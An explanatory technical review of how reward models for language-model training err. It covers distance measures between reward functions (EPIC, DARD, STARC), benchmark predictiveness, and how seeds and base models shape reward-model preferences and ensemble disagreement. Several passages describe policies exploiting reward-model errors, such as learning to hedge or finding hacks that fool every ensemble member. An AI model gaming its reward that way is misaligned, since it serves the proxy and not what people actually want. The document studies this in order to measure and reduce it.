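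The result can also depend on whether the policy was trained alongside the reward function or from scratch afterwards. Gleave and colleagues tested two reward functions that an adversarial method had learned alongside a policy in a maze task. Those policies earned about −5.4 and −5.1 in true reward, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished reward functions earned −27 and −31. McKinney, Duan and colleagues study these "relearning failures" in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* and point out that many earlier papers had checked only the policy trained alongside the reward.

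### Small average error, large regret

A reward model can have a tiny average error on its data and still cause large regret, meaning that the response it scores highest is much worse than the best one. Suppose its average absolute error is $\varepsilon$ and every possible response makes up at least a share $p$ of the data. The regret is at most the amount by which the model overrates its top-scoring response plus the amount by which it underrates the best response. Those two errors add at least $p$ times their sum to the average error, so the regret is at most $\varepsilon/p$. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the rarest response. Almost any particular page of text has a share so close to zero that the bound is too large to be useful.

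Say there are 1,000 equally common responses. The reward model correctly gives 999 of them their true score of 0, but gives the other a score of 8 when its true score is −2. The model's average error is 0.01, and a test set of 500 random pairs would include the bad response about once. The policy that best satisfies the penalised objective with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies that response's probability by $e^8$, about 2,981, before rescaling. The bad response then makes up 75% of the policy's responses, and the average true score falls from about 0 to −1.5. The penalty doesn't prevent this failure, even though the KL divergence is only 4.6, less than the bound for best-of-1,000 sampling.

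Real training may stop before it reaches the policy that a long run would approach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplified setting, with one prompt and exact updates, each response influences the policy update in proportion to its current probability. Errors on sufficiently rare responses therefore barely change the result within a fixed training time, but how rare the responses must be depends exponentially on the length of training. An error that is harmless in a short run can still dominate the policy that a long run approaches.

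### Distances between reward functions

Several research groups have defined distances between reward functions to try to bound regret without training a policy. In their setting, an agent acts step by step, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number to each transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step it lies in the future.

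A distance between reward models should ignore changes that never alter the best policy, such as multiplying every reward by a positive number. Another such change is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Over a long run, the terms from successive steps cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ from the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Similarly, comparisons between responses do not determine the constant added to all rewards for a given prompt, but this is harmless because the model cannot influence the prompt.

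**EPIC**, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison that Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes shaping. It replaces each reward function with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping raises $\Phi(s)$ by one, the first term falls by one, but the average of $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by one and cancels the change. EPIC then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed reward functions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

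$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2},$$

which is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent follows the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$, its regret under $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D(R_A,R_B).$$

The norm $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. The constant $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution can under-represent the transitions the two policies make. If a policy makes some transition half the time at one step, but that transition is only one in 1,000 of the coverage data, $K$ is at least 500 and the bound is very weak.

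They built a reward function called Mirage to show what happens in that case. In a maze task, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it is higher. The table compares Mirage with two reward functions learned from data. A policy trained on the true reward scores −5.2.

| Reward function | Distance from truth, random moves | Distance from truth, expert's moves | Distance from truth, mixture | True reward of trained policy |
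|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On data from random moves or from an expert, Mirage looks closer to the truth than either learned reward function. Random moves rarely reach the mirage state because it is far away, behind a wall, and the expert has no reason to go there. A mixture of expert and random moves gets around the wall and then explores, so it reaches the mirage state and exposes the error. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any method that only queries a reward model can predict the model's behaviour only on the transitions the method visits. Broad coverage helps, but evaluators have to choose which transitions to cover without knowing where the errors are.

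Covering impossible transitions causes trouble of its own. Because EPIC draws the states $S$ and $S'$ independently, it may ask a learned reward function to score a household robot that teleports across a room. No such event appeared in training, so the score is more or less arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with **DARD**, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It keeps EPIC's two stages but draws the next states from a model of the environment:

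$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is now a state that the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ one that it could reach from $s'$. The last term can still pair states that don't quite follow one another, but they are at least close together.

In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward function learned from comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one learned from numerical labels (0.165 against 0.182). This order was wrong, since the policy trained on the comparison-based reward earned 33 and the one trained on the label-based reward earned 82. DARD gave the correct order, with distances of 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one. However, DARD needs a good model of the environment, and it works poorly where all the transitions available from a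 state earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the real differences.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, asked for a stronger guarantee. They wanted a small distance to ensure low regret and a large distance to ensure that high regret is possible. A **STARC** distance, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, takes three steps. The first removes shaping, along with any difference in how a reward function divides an action's expected reward among its possible outcomes. One way to do this is

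$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy expects from state $s$. The second step divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two standardised functions.

Switching from one policy to another that $R_2$ rates at least as highly may lose reward under $R_1$. The largest such loss over all pairs of policies, as a share of the range between the best and worst possible results under $R_1$, lies between $L$ and $U$ times the STARC distance, where $L$ and $U$ are positive constants for the environment. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

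EPIC offers neither bound in this form. Its bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. This objection doesn't apply to STARC because its distances depend on the environment.

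STARC's stronger theory brings a moderate gain in practice. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. When STARC was estimated from samples in a larger environment, the distance between the true reward and an equivalent shaped version came out at about 0.9 instead of 0. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order, so they may be more useful for ranking reward models than for certifying that one is close to the true reward.

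*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that EPIC reduces to the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ between the raw rewards when a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. The same holds for a language reward model that scores complete responses to one prompt. In the ten-response example, the distances from the truth are 0.52 for A and 0.46 for B.

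With many prompts, the correlation needs to be computed within each prompt, because pooling all the scores mixes agreement about prompts with agreement about responses. If two models have similar constants for each prompt, the pooled correlation can be near 1 even when the models disagree about every response. These constants are often far from random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, predicted one reward model's average score for each prompt from the prompt alone, explaining 46% to 59% of the variation for five language models.

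### Stand-ins for the true objective

Measuring a reward model's distance from the true objective requires either the true objective or a substitute for it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, which limits how much error a substitute can introduce. If a substitute is within 0.2 of the true objective and a reward model is within 0.1 of the substitute, the reward model is within 0.3 of the true objective. But the distance between the substitute and the true objective is usually unknown.

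A gold reward model, like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments, makes that number zero by definition. Researchers can then take as many measurements as they like, but the results describe how one network departs from another. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for training and a larger reward model for evaluation. They worried that the larger model's errors would match those of the smaller ones because it had trained on the same comparisons, so they added a separate language model that had not seen them as a judge. It judged each pair of responses eight times in each order, and they took the majority verdict.

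Another substitute for the true objective is a reward model trained on a separate half of the data. Bai and colleagues ran this check with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two models' scores diverged at every size, but larger reward models were more robust. The check needs no new labels, but it halves the data available to train each model. Bai and colleagues call it inconclusive because models trained on the two halves may have the same weaknesses.

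Fresh human judgements can detect errors that all the reward models share, as long as people notice them. Bai and colleagues saved policies at several points in training and had crowdworkers compare their responses. If the reward model's scores are accurate, a policy that has gained two points should win 88% of comparisons with its starting point. The policies improved a good deal, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the win rates predicted from its scores. This method is slow and expensive, and crowdworkers miss some errors too. Bai and colleagues mention that theirs often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

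Some tasks have exact checkers, such as programs that compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Checkers cost little to run and don't inherit mistakes from human comparisons. Shang and colleagues point out that they are imperfect too. Mathematical checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread an answer, and a set of tests never covers everything a program should do. Checkers also leave out most of what people want from an assistant, including tone, tact and judgement.

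When there is no stand-in for the true objective, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by their distances from one another. They argue that models in larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but that is doubtful for models trained on the same comparisons.

### What benchmark scores predict

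Public benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy on fixed sets of responses. The best known is RewardBench. Its second version, RewardBench 2 (2025), mostly uses sets of four responses and gives a reward model credit only if it scores the right one highest. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) reports top scores of 94% on the first version and 84% on the second. Although these scores are high, recent training experiments have found that they are a poor guide to which reward model will produce the best policy.

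In the most direct test, Shang and colleagues chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each one to train four small language models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold standard. They correlated each reward model's accuracy with the improvement in gold score. The correlation stayed below 0.4, even for improved accuracy measures, and was sometimes negative. The results were similar when they used RewardBench 2 accuracy, a different gold model, or a GPT model as the judge.

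Part of the explanation is that some reward model errors have little effect on policy gradient training. Training generally raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lowers the rest, so if the reward model ranks two below-average responses in the wrong order, both still become less likely. Other errors can even help. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy choosing among a best response worth 1, a decent one worth 0.8 and several bad ones worth −1. When the decent response started out much more common than the best one, training on the true rewards left the policy stuck on the decent response for a long time. When the reward function wrongly gave the decent response −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

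They therefore proposed harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a mistake if the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's average. In the ten-response example, suppose the policy produces all ten equally often, so the average score is 4.5. All nine of A's mistakes still count, because A gives the worst response 9 points. Only five of B's fifteen count, because the worst response is the only one that B both ranks above a better response and scores above 4.5. A stays at 80% and B rises to 89%, which puts them in the right order. In the training experiments, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak.

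Other benchmarks vary in how well they predict downstream results. In counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results, and 0.70 for a benchmark built for counselling. It scored the chosen replies by their similarity to a counsellor's, which is only a rough proxy for quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers responses tailored to individual users. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, while two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The same benchmark scored above 0.9 for both on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking, so a benchmark's apparent usefulness depends heavily on the measure used.

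Checking more than a reward model's final verdict may help. *R-Align* (2026) found that for generative reward models, accuracy alone was a weak predictor of how well the trained policies performed. A score that also required sound reasons in the written critique correlated at 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark. Reward models that output only a number give no reasons to check, but they can be tested for calibration, which is how well the gap between two responses' scores matches how often the model is right. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on data like their training data. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings differ enough that each adds some information.

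Nearly all these tests rely on one response being better than the others. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that many prompts have several equally good answers, which a reward model should score about the same. They measure two properties separately. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than some tolerance. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses score within that tolerance of each other.

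One of their prompts asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. On the part of RewardBench 2 that includes prompts with several correct answers, four leading reward models had discriminative ability between 93% and 99% but specificity between 35% and 45%, with a tolerance of a tenth of the normalised spread of scores for each prompt. ArmoRM, the gold standard in Shang and colleagues' main experiment, had the lowest specificity of the four. Some of the improvement measured in that experiment may therefore reflect ArmoRM's arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, because results with other judges were similar.

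Low specificity matters because a policy can learn whatever feature the reward model uses to separate equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues built a dataset where most comparisons rewarded following instructions, but 20% favored the response with hedging words such as "possibly" when both responses were equally correct. Policies trained on the resulting reward model first got better at following instructions, then hedged more and more and got worse at the task. When the researchers grouped nearby scores into a few levels, so that small differences earned no reward, the policies hedged less and kept most of their ability. They also tested grouping with the four existing reward models on mathematics and instruction-following tasks, using exact checkers as a stand-in for the truth. Grouping gave clearly better policies in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other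 14.

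## How far apart do reward models trained on the same feedback end up?

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to reach almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, yet they often give their highest scores to different responses from a large set. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning has a modest effect on how much they differ, and changing the seed for pretraining has a larger one. Starting from another company's base model also causes a consistent shift in which values the reward model scores highly.

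### Changing only the random seed

The cleanest experiment on seeds is still the one Eisenstein and colleagues ran in 2023. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of a large text corpus that each copy saw. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of replies from a dialogue assistant. For the third, the reward models learned from labelled examples to judge whether one text supports another, and then scored news summaries for factual consistency.

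The table gives the average held-out accuracy of each set of 25 models, with the standard deviation.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The standard deviation in accuracy is never more than 1.2 percentage points, so a developer has almost no reason to choose one of the 25 models over another based on accuracy.

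The reward models differed more when they were used to select the best summary. Eisenstein and colleagues drew up to 64 summaries of each Reddit post, took the one each reward model scored highest, and scored it with the other models. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Summaries to choose from | Chooser's own score | Score from models with same pretraining seed | Score from models with other pretraining seeds | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, other pretraining seeds |
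|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

Two reward models scoring the same 64 summaries gave the top score to the same one 26% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed and 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, compared with under 2% by chance. Models with different top choices can still score those summaries similarly, because 64 summaries of one post usually include several good ones. A model scored its top summary 2.21 points above an average one. Other models with the same pretraining seed scored that summary 1.96 points above average, or 89% of the original gain, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 points above average, or 76%.

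These percentages hardly depend on the number of summaries. With only two to choose from, they are 90% and 76%. A simple statistical model explains why. Suppose two models' scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with equal spread and correlation $\rho$. If a response scores $k$ points above average on one model, its expected score on the other is $\rho k$ points above average. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of the correlation, about 0.89 within a pretraining seed and 0.76 across seeds. The same assumption predicts how often two models will agree on the better of two random responses:

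$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

This gives 85% within a pretraining seed and 77% across seeds, very close to the 86% and 78% that Eisenstein and colleagues measured.

The correlations also give a rough breakdown of the variation in a model's scores for one prompt. Models with the same pretraining seed differ only through fine-tuning, and their scores correlate at 0.89, so fine-tuning accounts for about 11% of the variation. Changing the pretraining seed lowers the correlation to 0.76, so pretraining accounts for about 13%. The remaining 76% is common to all the models and includes shared error as well as real differences in quality between responses.

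This breakdown suggests why the type of ensemble matters. Averaging a finetune ensemble of five shrinks the fine-tuning part from 11% to about 2% but leaves the pretraining part at 13%. Averaging a pretrain ensemble of five shrinks both parts, from a combined 24% to about 5%. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that pretrain ensembles generally gave better policies than finetune ensembles, although some hacks worked against every member of both kinds of ensemble.

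Larger models mostly agreed less. From the smallest size to the largest, agreement on the best of 64 summaries fell from 59% to 43% between models with the same pretraining seed and from 30% to 26% between models with different ones. Agreement on the best of 32 assistant replies fell from 55% to 47% between models with the same pretraining seed but rose from 32% to 35% between models with different ones. Fine-tuning seeds therefore had more effect in the larger models, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

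Training a policy on one of the reward models increased the disagreement. On the summary task, the average rank correlation between reward models fell during training, most sharply when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the policy becomes tuned to the preferences of the particular reward model it trains against. Part of the fall may instead occur because optimisation can make a policy's responses more alike, and two reward models will agree less on how to rank five similar summaries than five varied ones.

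In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models from one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same data and settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. Each model has its own zero point, so these differences are weaker evidence of real disagreement than the choices in the T5 experiment.

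### Scoring every one-word answer

The five pretraining seeds produced models with the same architecture and the same source of text. Base models from different companies vary in both, and in their tuning after pretraining. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used the same question about the greatest thing ever and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or piece of text that the model processes as one unit, and Llama 3 has about 128,000 while Gemma 2 has about 256,000. Because the search covers every one-token answer, the result doesn't depend on which answers a policy produces.

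The models' scores were on very different scales, averaging −30 for one and +17 for another, so the researchers compared rankings. They found large differences even between two models from the same developer. The Gemma-based model preferred "love" to "freedom" and ranked slurs and words for violence last, while the Llama-based model put many fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected responses of the training data, in which case retraining with new random seeds would not fix the problem.

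The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. That number is hard to interpret because the ten models also differed in developer, size and often training data. When the researchers added RewardBench leaderboard positions to the analysis, similarity in position explained most of the pattern and base model added only a little. But the three highest-placed models were all large Gemma models and the next six were all Llama models, so ten models are too few to separate the effect of the base model from that of general quality.

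### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast between "freedom" and "love" more systematically, using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, or pursuing individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability". The other covers communion, or forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". The researchers scored these words with ten public reward models, using 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

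When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models leaned towards agency and Gemma-based models towards communion. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A reward model that simply gave high scores to certain words would not show this reversal. The differences were medium-sized, with a standardised effect (Cohen's *d*) of 0.40 to 0.43.

Llama-based models lean toward agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The top ten for Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

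A second word list covered five moral themes. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question became negative. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a preference for the words themselves more than for what they describe.

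### Tracing the lean to pretraining

Christian and colleagues traced the tendency to the underlying language models. They ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how likely a small Llama model and a small Gemma model were to give each as an answer. The pattern, including the reversal for negative questions, appeared even in the pretrained versions, before any tuning to follow instructions.

They also searched for the biggest differences between the two models without relying on a word list. The method runs the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty backwards, which gives the reward that would turn one language model into another. If $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to an answer $y$, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

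$$r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + C,$$

where $C$ is the usual constant for the prompt. The formula has a practical flaw, which is that it gives extreme values to answers neither model would ever produce. If an answer's probability goes from one in a billion to one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. If another's goes from 10% to 40%, a far more noticeable change, the logarithm is only 1.4. The researchers therefore weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

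$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(p(y)+q(y)\big)\,\big(\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big).$$

The first answer now scores about 0.000003 and the second about 0.35. As a test, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "tradition". By the weighted measure, those words were the ten largest differences from the original.

In a comparison of Llama and Gemma, the word that most distinguished Llama was "Freedom", while "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models don't seem to lose these leanings.

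Christian and colleagues had already found another likely trace of pretraining in their 2025 study. Most of the reward models gave higher scores to more common English words. After they allowed for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest" thing, eight when it asked for the "worst", and only two when it asked for the "best". Unlike the contrast between Llama and Gemma, this preference could be an error that different base models share.

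### How much preference training removes

Public reward models differ in too many ways to show how a lean persists through training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own on identical comparisons. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps. In the main experiment, they made two passes over Skywork, a public dataset of about 77,000 comparisons.

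The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, and training on the same comparisons narrowed it over the first four saved copies. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" moved up the ranking and "neighbors" and "volunteers" moved down. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "compromises" moved up and "accuracy" moved down. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and part of the gap remained.

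With 16 comparisons per training step, the gap stopped narrowing before the models had seen the whole dataset once. In a second set of runs, which used samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different collection, the gap was smaller with larger samples. The estimate that about 100,000 comparisons remove most of the gap comes from these runs. It is rough because the researchers fixed the random seed, so the runs do not show how much the gap would vary by chance. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of what the reward model inherits.

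The Qwen-based reward model was an exception to the narrowing and still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one did, and in the main experiment this preference, if anything, grew. A dataset that nearly closes the gap between one pair of base models may therefore do little to narrow the gap between another pair.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that these training runs relied on very short answers and tested only two of many dimensions of value. One-word answers are also very unlike the reward models' training data. After training, the Qwen-based model gave its highest score to the token "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of the standard disclaimer in software licences.

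### Full-length responses

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from ordinary responses in *RewardBench 2*. They trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the data and the settings. The table shows the best Llama-based and Qwen-based models of similar size, both trained on the same mix of two datasets.

| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.3 | 74.7 |
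| Following precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| Staying on topic | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| Several correct answers | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| Average | 72.8 | 73.3 |

The averages are within half a point of each other, but four of the six tests show gaps of roughly ten points. The comparison is less controlled than the one-word experiments because each column reports the best of several runs with different settings and seeds. Many of the labels also came from GPT-4o rather than people. Still, the roughly one-point random variation in accuracy seen in the T5 experiment would not produce gaps this large.

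Some of these gaps reflect ability more than values. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and a reward model that can follow a calculation is better able to reward the correct answer. The safety result is harder to classify because it depends on both how well the reward model recognises harmful requests and how strongly it favours refusing them.

Malik and colleagues found another inherited preference when they had their reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family derived from Llama) ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

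### Comparing seeds with base models

These experiments don't measure the effects of the seed and the base model on a common scale, so they can't show which matters more. The 2025 token study also had its ten public reward models rank about 7,500 topics from Wikipedia. The average Kendall correlation between two models was 0.55, so they put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time. T5 reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the better of two summaries at the same rate. But ordering the Wikipedia topics, which ranged from "Compassion" to "The Holocaust", should be much easier than choosing between two summaries that the same policy wrote of one post. The matching rates therefore don't show that changing the seed has as much effect as changing the base model, developer and data.

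A direct comparison of the effects of seed and base model would train reward models from several base models, with several seeds for each, and have them all score the same responses. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the seed but used only T5, while Christian and colleagues varied the base model but kept the seed fixed.

The effects of a seed are random, while Llama's lean towards agency recurs across model sizes, developers and datasets. Adding members from other families to an ensemble could offset the lean, but the result would depend on which families the developer chose. For example, adding Gemma and Qwen to a Llama ensemble would add two members that lean towards communion.

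### Which model is closer to human values?

Neither the seed experiment nor the 2026 study of base models can answer this. People might still prefer the summary that one T5 model scores highest, even when other T5 models score it lower. The 2026 study has no human ranking of agency and communion words to compare with the models' rankings. People also differ in how much they value independence and relationships, so the correct balance isn't clear.

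The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also compared reward models with human judgements. It used Wikipedia topics from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two topics and choose which they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The Kendall correlation between a reward model and the human ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. At the average, a model and the human ranking put a random pair of topics in the same order about 65% of the time. The reward models agreed with one another considerably more than with these users.

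Some of the disagreement looks harmless. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one put "Sports bra" at the top. One of the more serious differences is that "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but averaged 6,591st among the reward models, close to the bottom. The researchers suggest that training against harmful content may have made the models avoid the topic altogether.

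The website is a weak substitute for human values in general. Its users chose to take part, were probably not representative of any wider population, and saw pictures that the reward models did not. They also answered a slightly different question. "Which do you rank higher?" let them choose the standard, while the prompt for the reward models asked for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. A reward model could therefore match the website's ranking more closely than other reward models do and still be worse at predicting what people want from an assistant.

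## What can disagreement reveal about error in principle?

Developers can measure how much several reward models disagree without knowing the true objective, but they care about error, which is the distance between the models' scores and that objective. Afrin and Shihab derived formulas for both. The models' total individual error splits into their disagreement and the error of their average score. If the individual errors stay the same size, the average score therefore gets less accurate as the models agree more closely.

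### Assumptions about the scores

For one prompt and an ensemble of $J$ members, member $i$'s error on a response is $e_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is the error all members share and $u_i$ is the member's own. Before comparing errors, Afrin and Shihab put the scores on one scale by subtracting a constant from each member's scores and dividing by a scale factor, both estimated on separate data. Converting scores to ranks would not be enough, because the gap between first and second place may be two points for one member and almost zero for another.

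The formulas also need a fixed source of responses, such as the starting policy, over which each member's errors average to zero. The arbitrary constant in a member's scores for a prompt counts as an offset, not as error. Offsets that differ between members inflate disagreement. For example, in a four-member ensemble, offsets of +1, +1, −1 and −1 add 1 to the expected disagreement. Rescaling scores over a whole dataset doesn't remove these differences in offset, so the formulas below assume that all members have the same offset.

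Finally, all members have the same error variance $s$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two members' errors. The correlation between their scores is usually higher than $\rho$, because good responses tend to get high scores from every member.

### Disagreement and the error of the average

The variance of a sum of $J$ errors contains $J$ terms equal to $s$, one for each member, and $J(J-1)$ terms that average $\rho s$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the error variance of the ensemble's average score:

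$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = s\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

Disagreement $D$ on a response is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The true score is the same for every member, so it drops out and only the spread of the errors remains. For any list of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the spread around it. Applied to the errors, this means that $s = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) + \mathbb{E}[D]$, and therefore

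$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}.$$

The table shows both quantities for four members with $s = 1$.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the error variance of the average grows by almost half and disagreement falls by four fifths. A developer who watched only disagreement would think the ensemble had improved. The top row shows the lowest correlation that four equally variable errors can have. At that correlation the errors cancel completely, so the average has no error when disagreement is highest.

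Low disagreement can also mean that the members' errors are small. The table doesn't show this because it holds the size of the individual errors fixed. If $s$ doubles and the correlation stays at 0.5, the error variance of the average doubles to 1.25 and disagreement doubles to 0.75. So disagreement can pick out difficult responses if the members' errors on them are larger but no more correlated than usual.

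Adding members reduces the error variance only up to a point. The variance can also be written as $s\rho + s(1-\rho)/J$, and only the second term shrinks as $J$ grows. With $s = 1$ and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.5625 for eight members, 0.505 for a hundred, and never below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of independent members, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.5, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the effective number can't exceed two however many members are added. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 1.11.

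If the shared and member-specific errors are independent, the formulas become

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The variance of the shared error appears only in the first formula.

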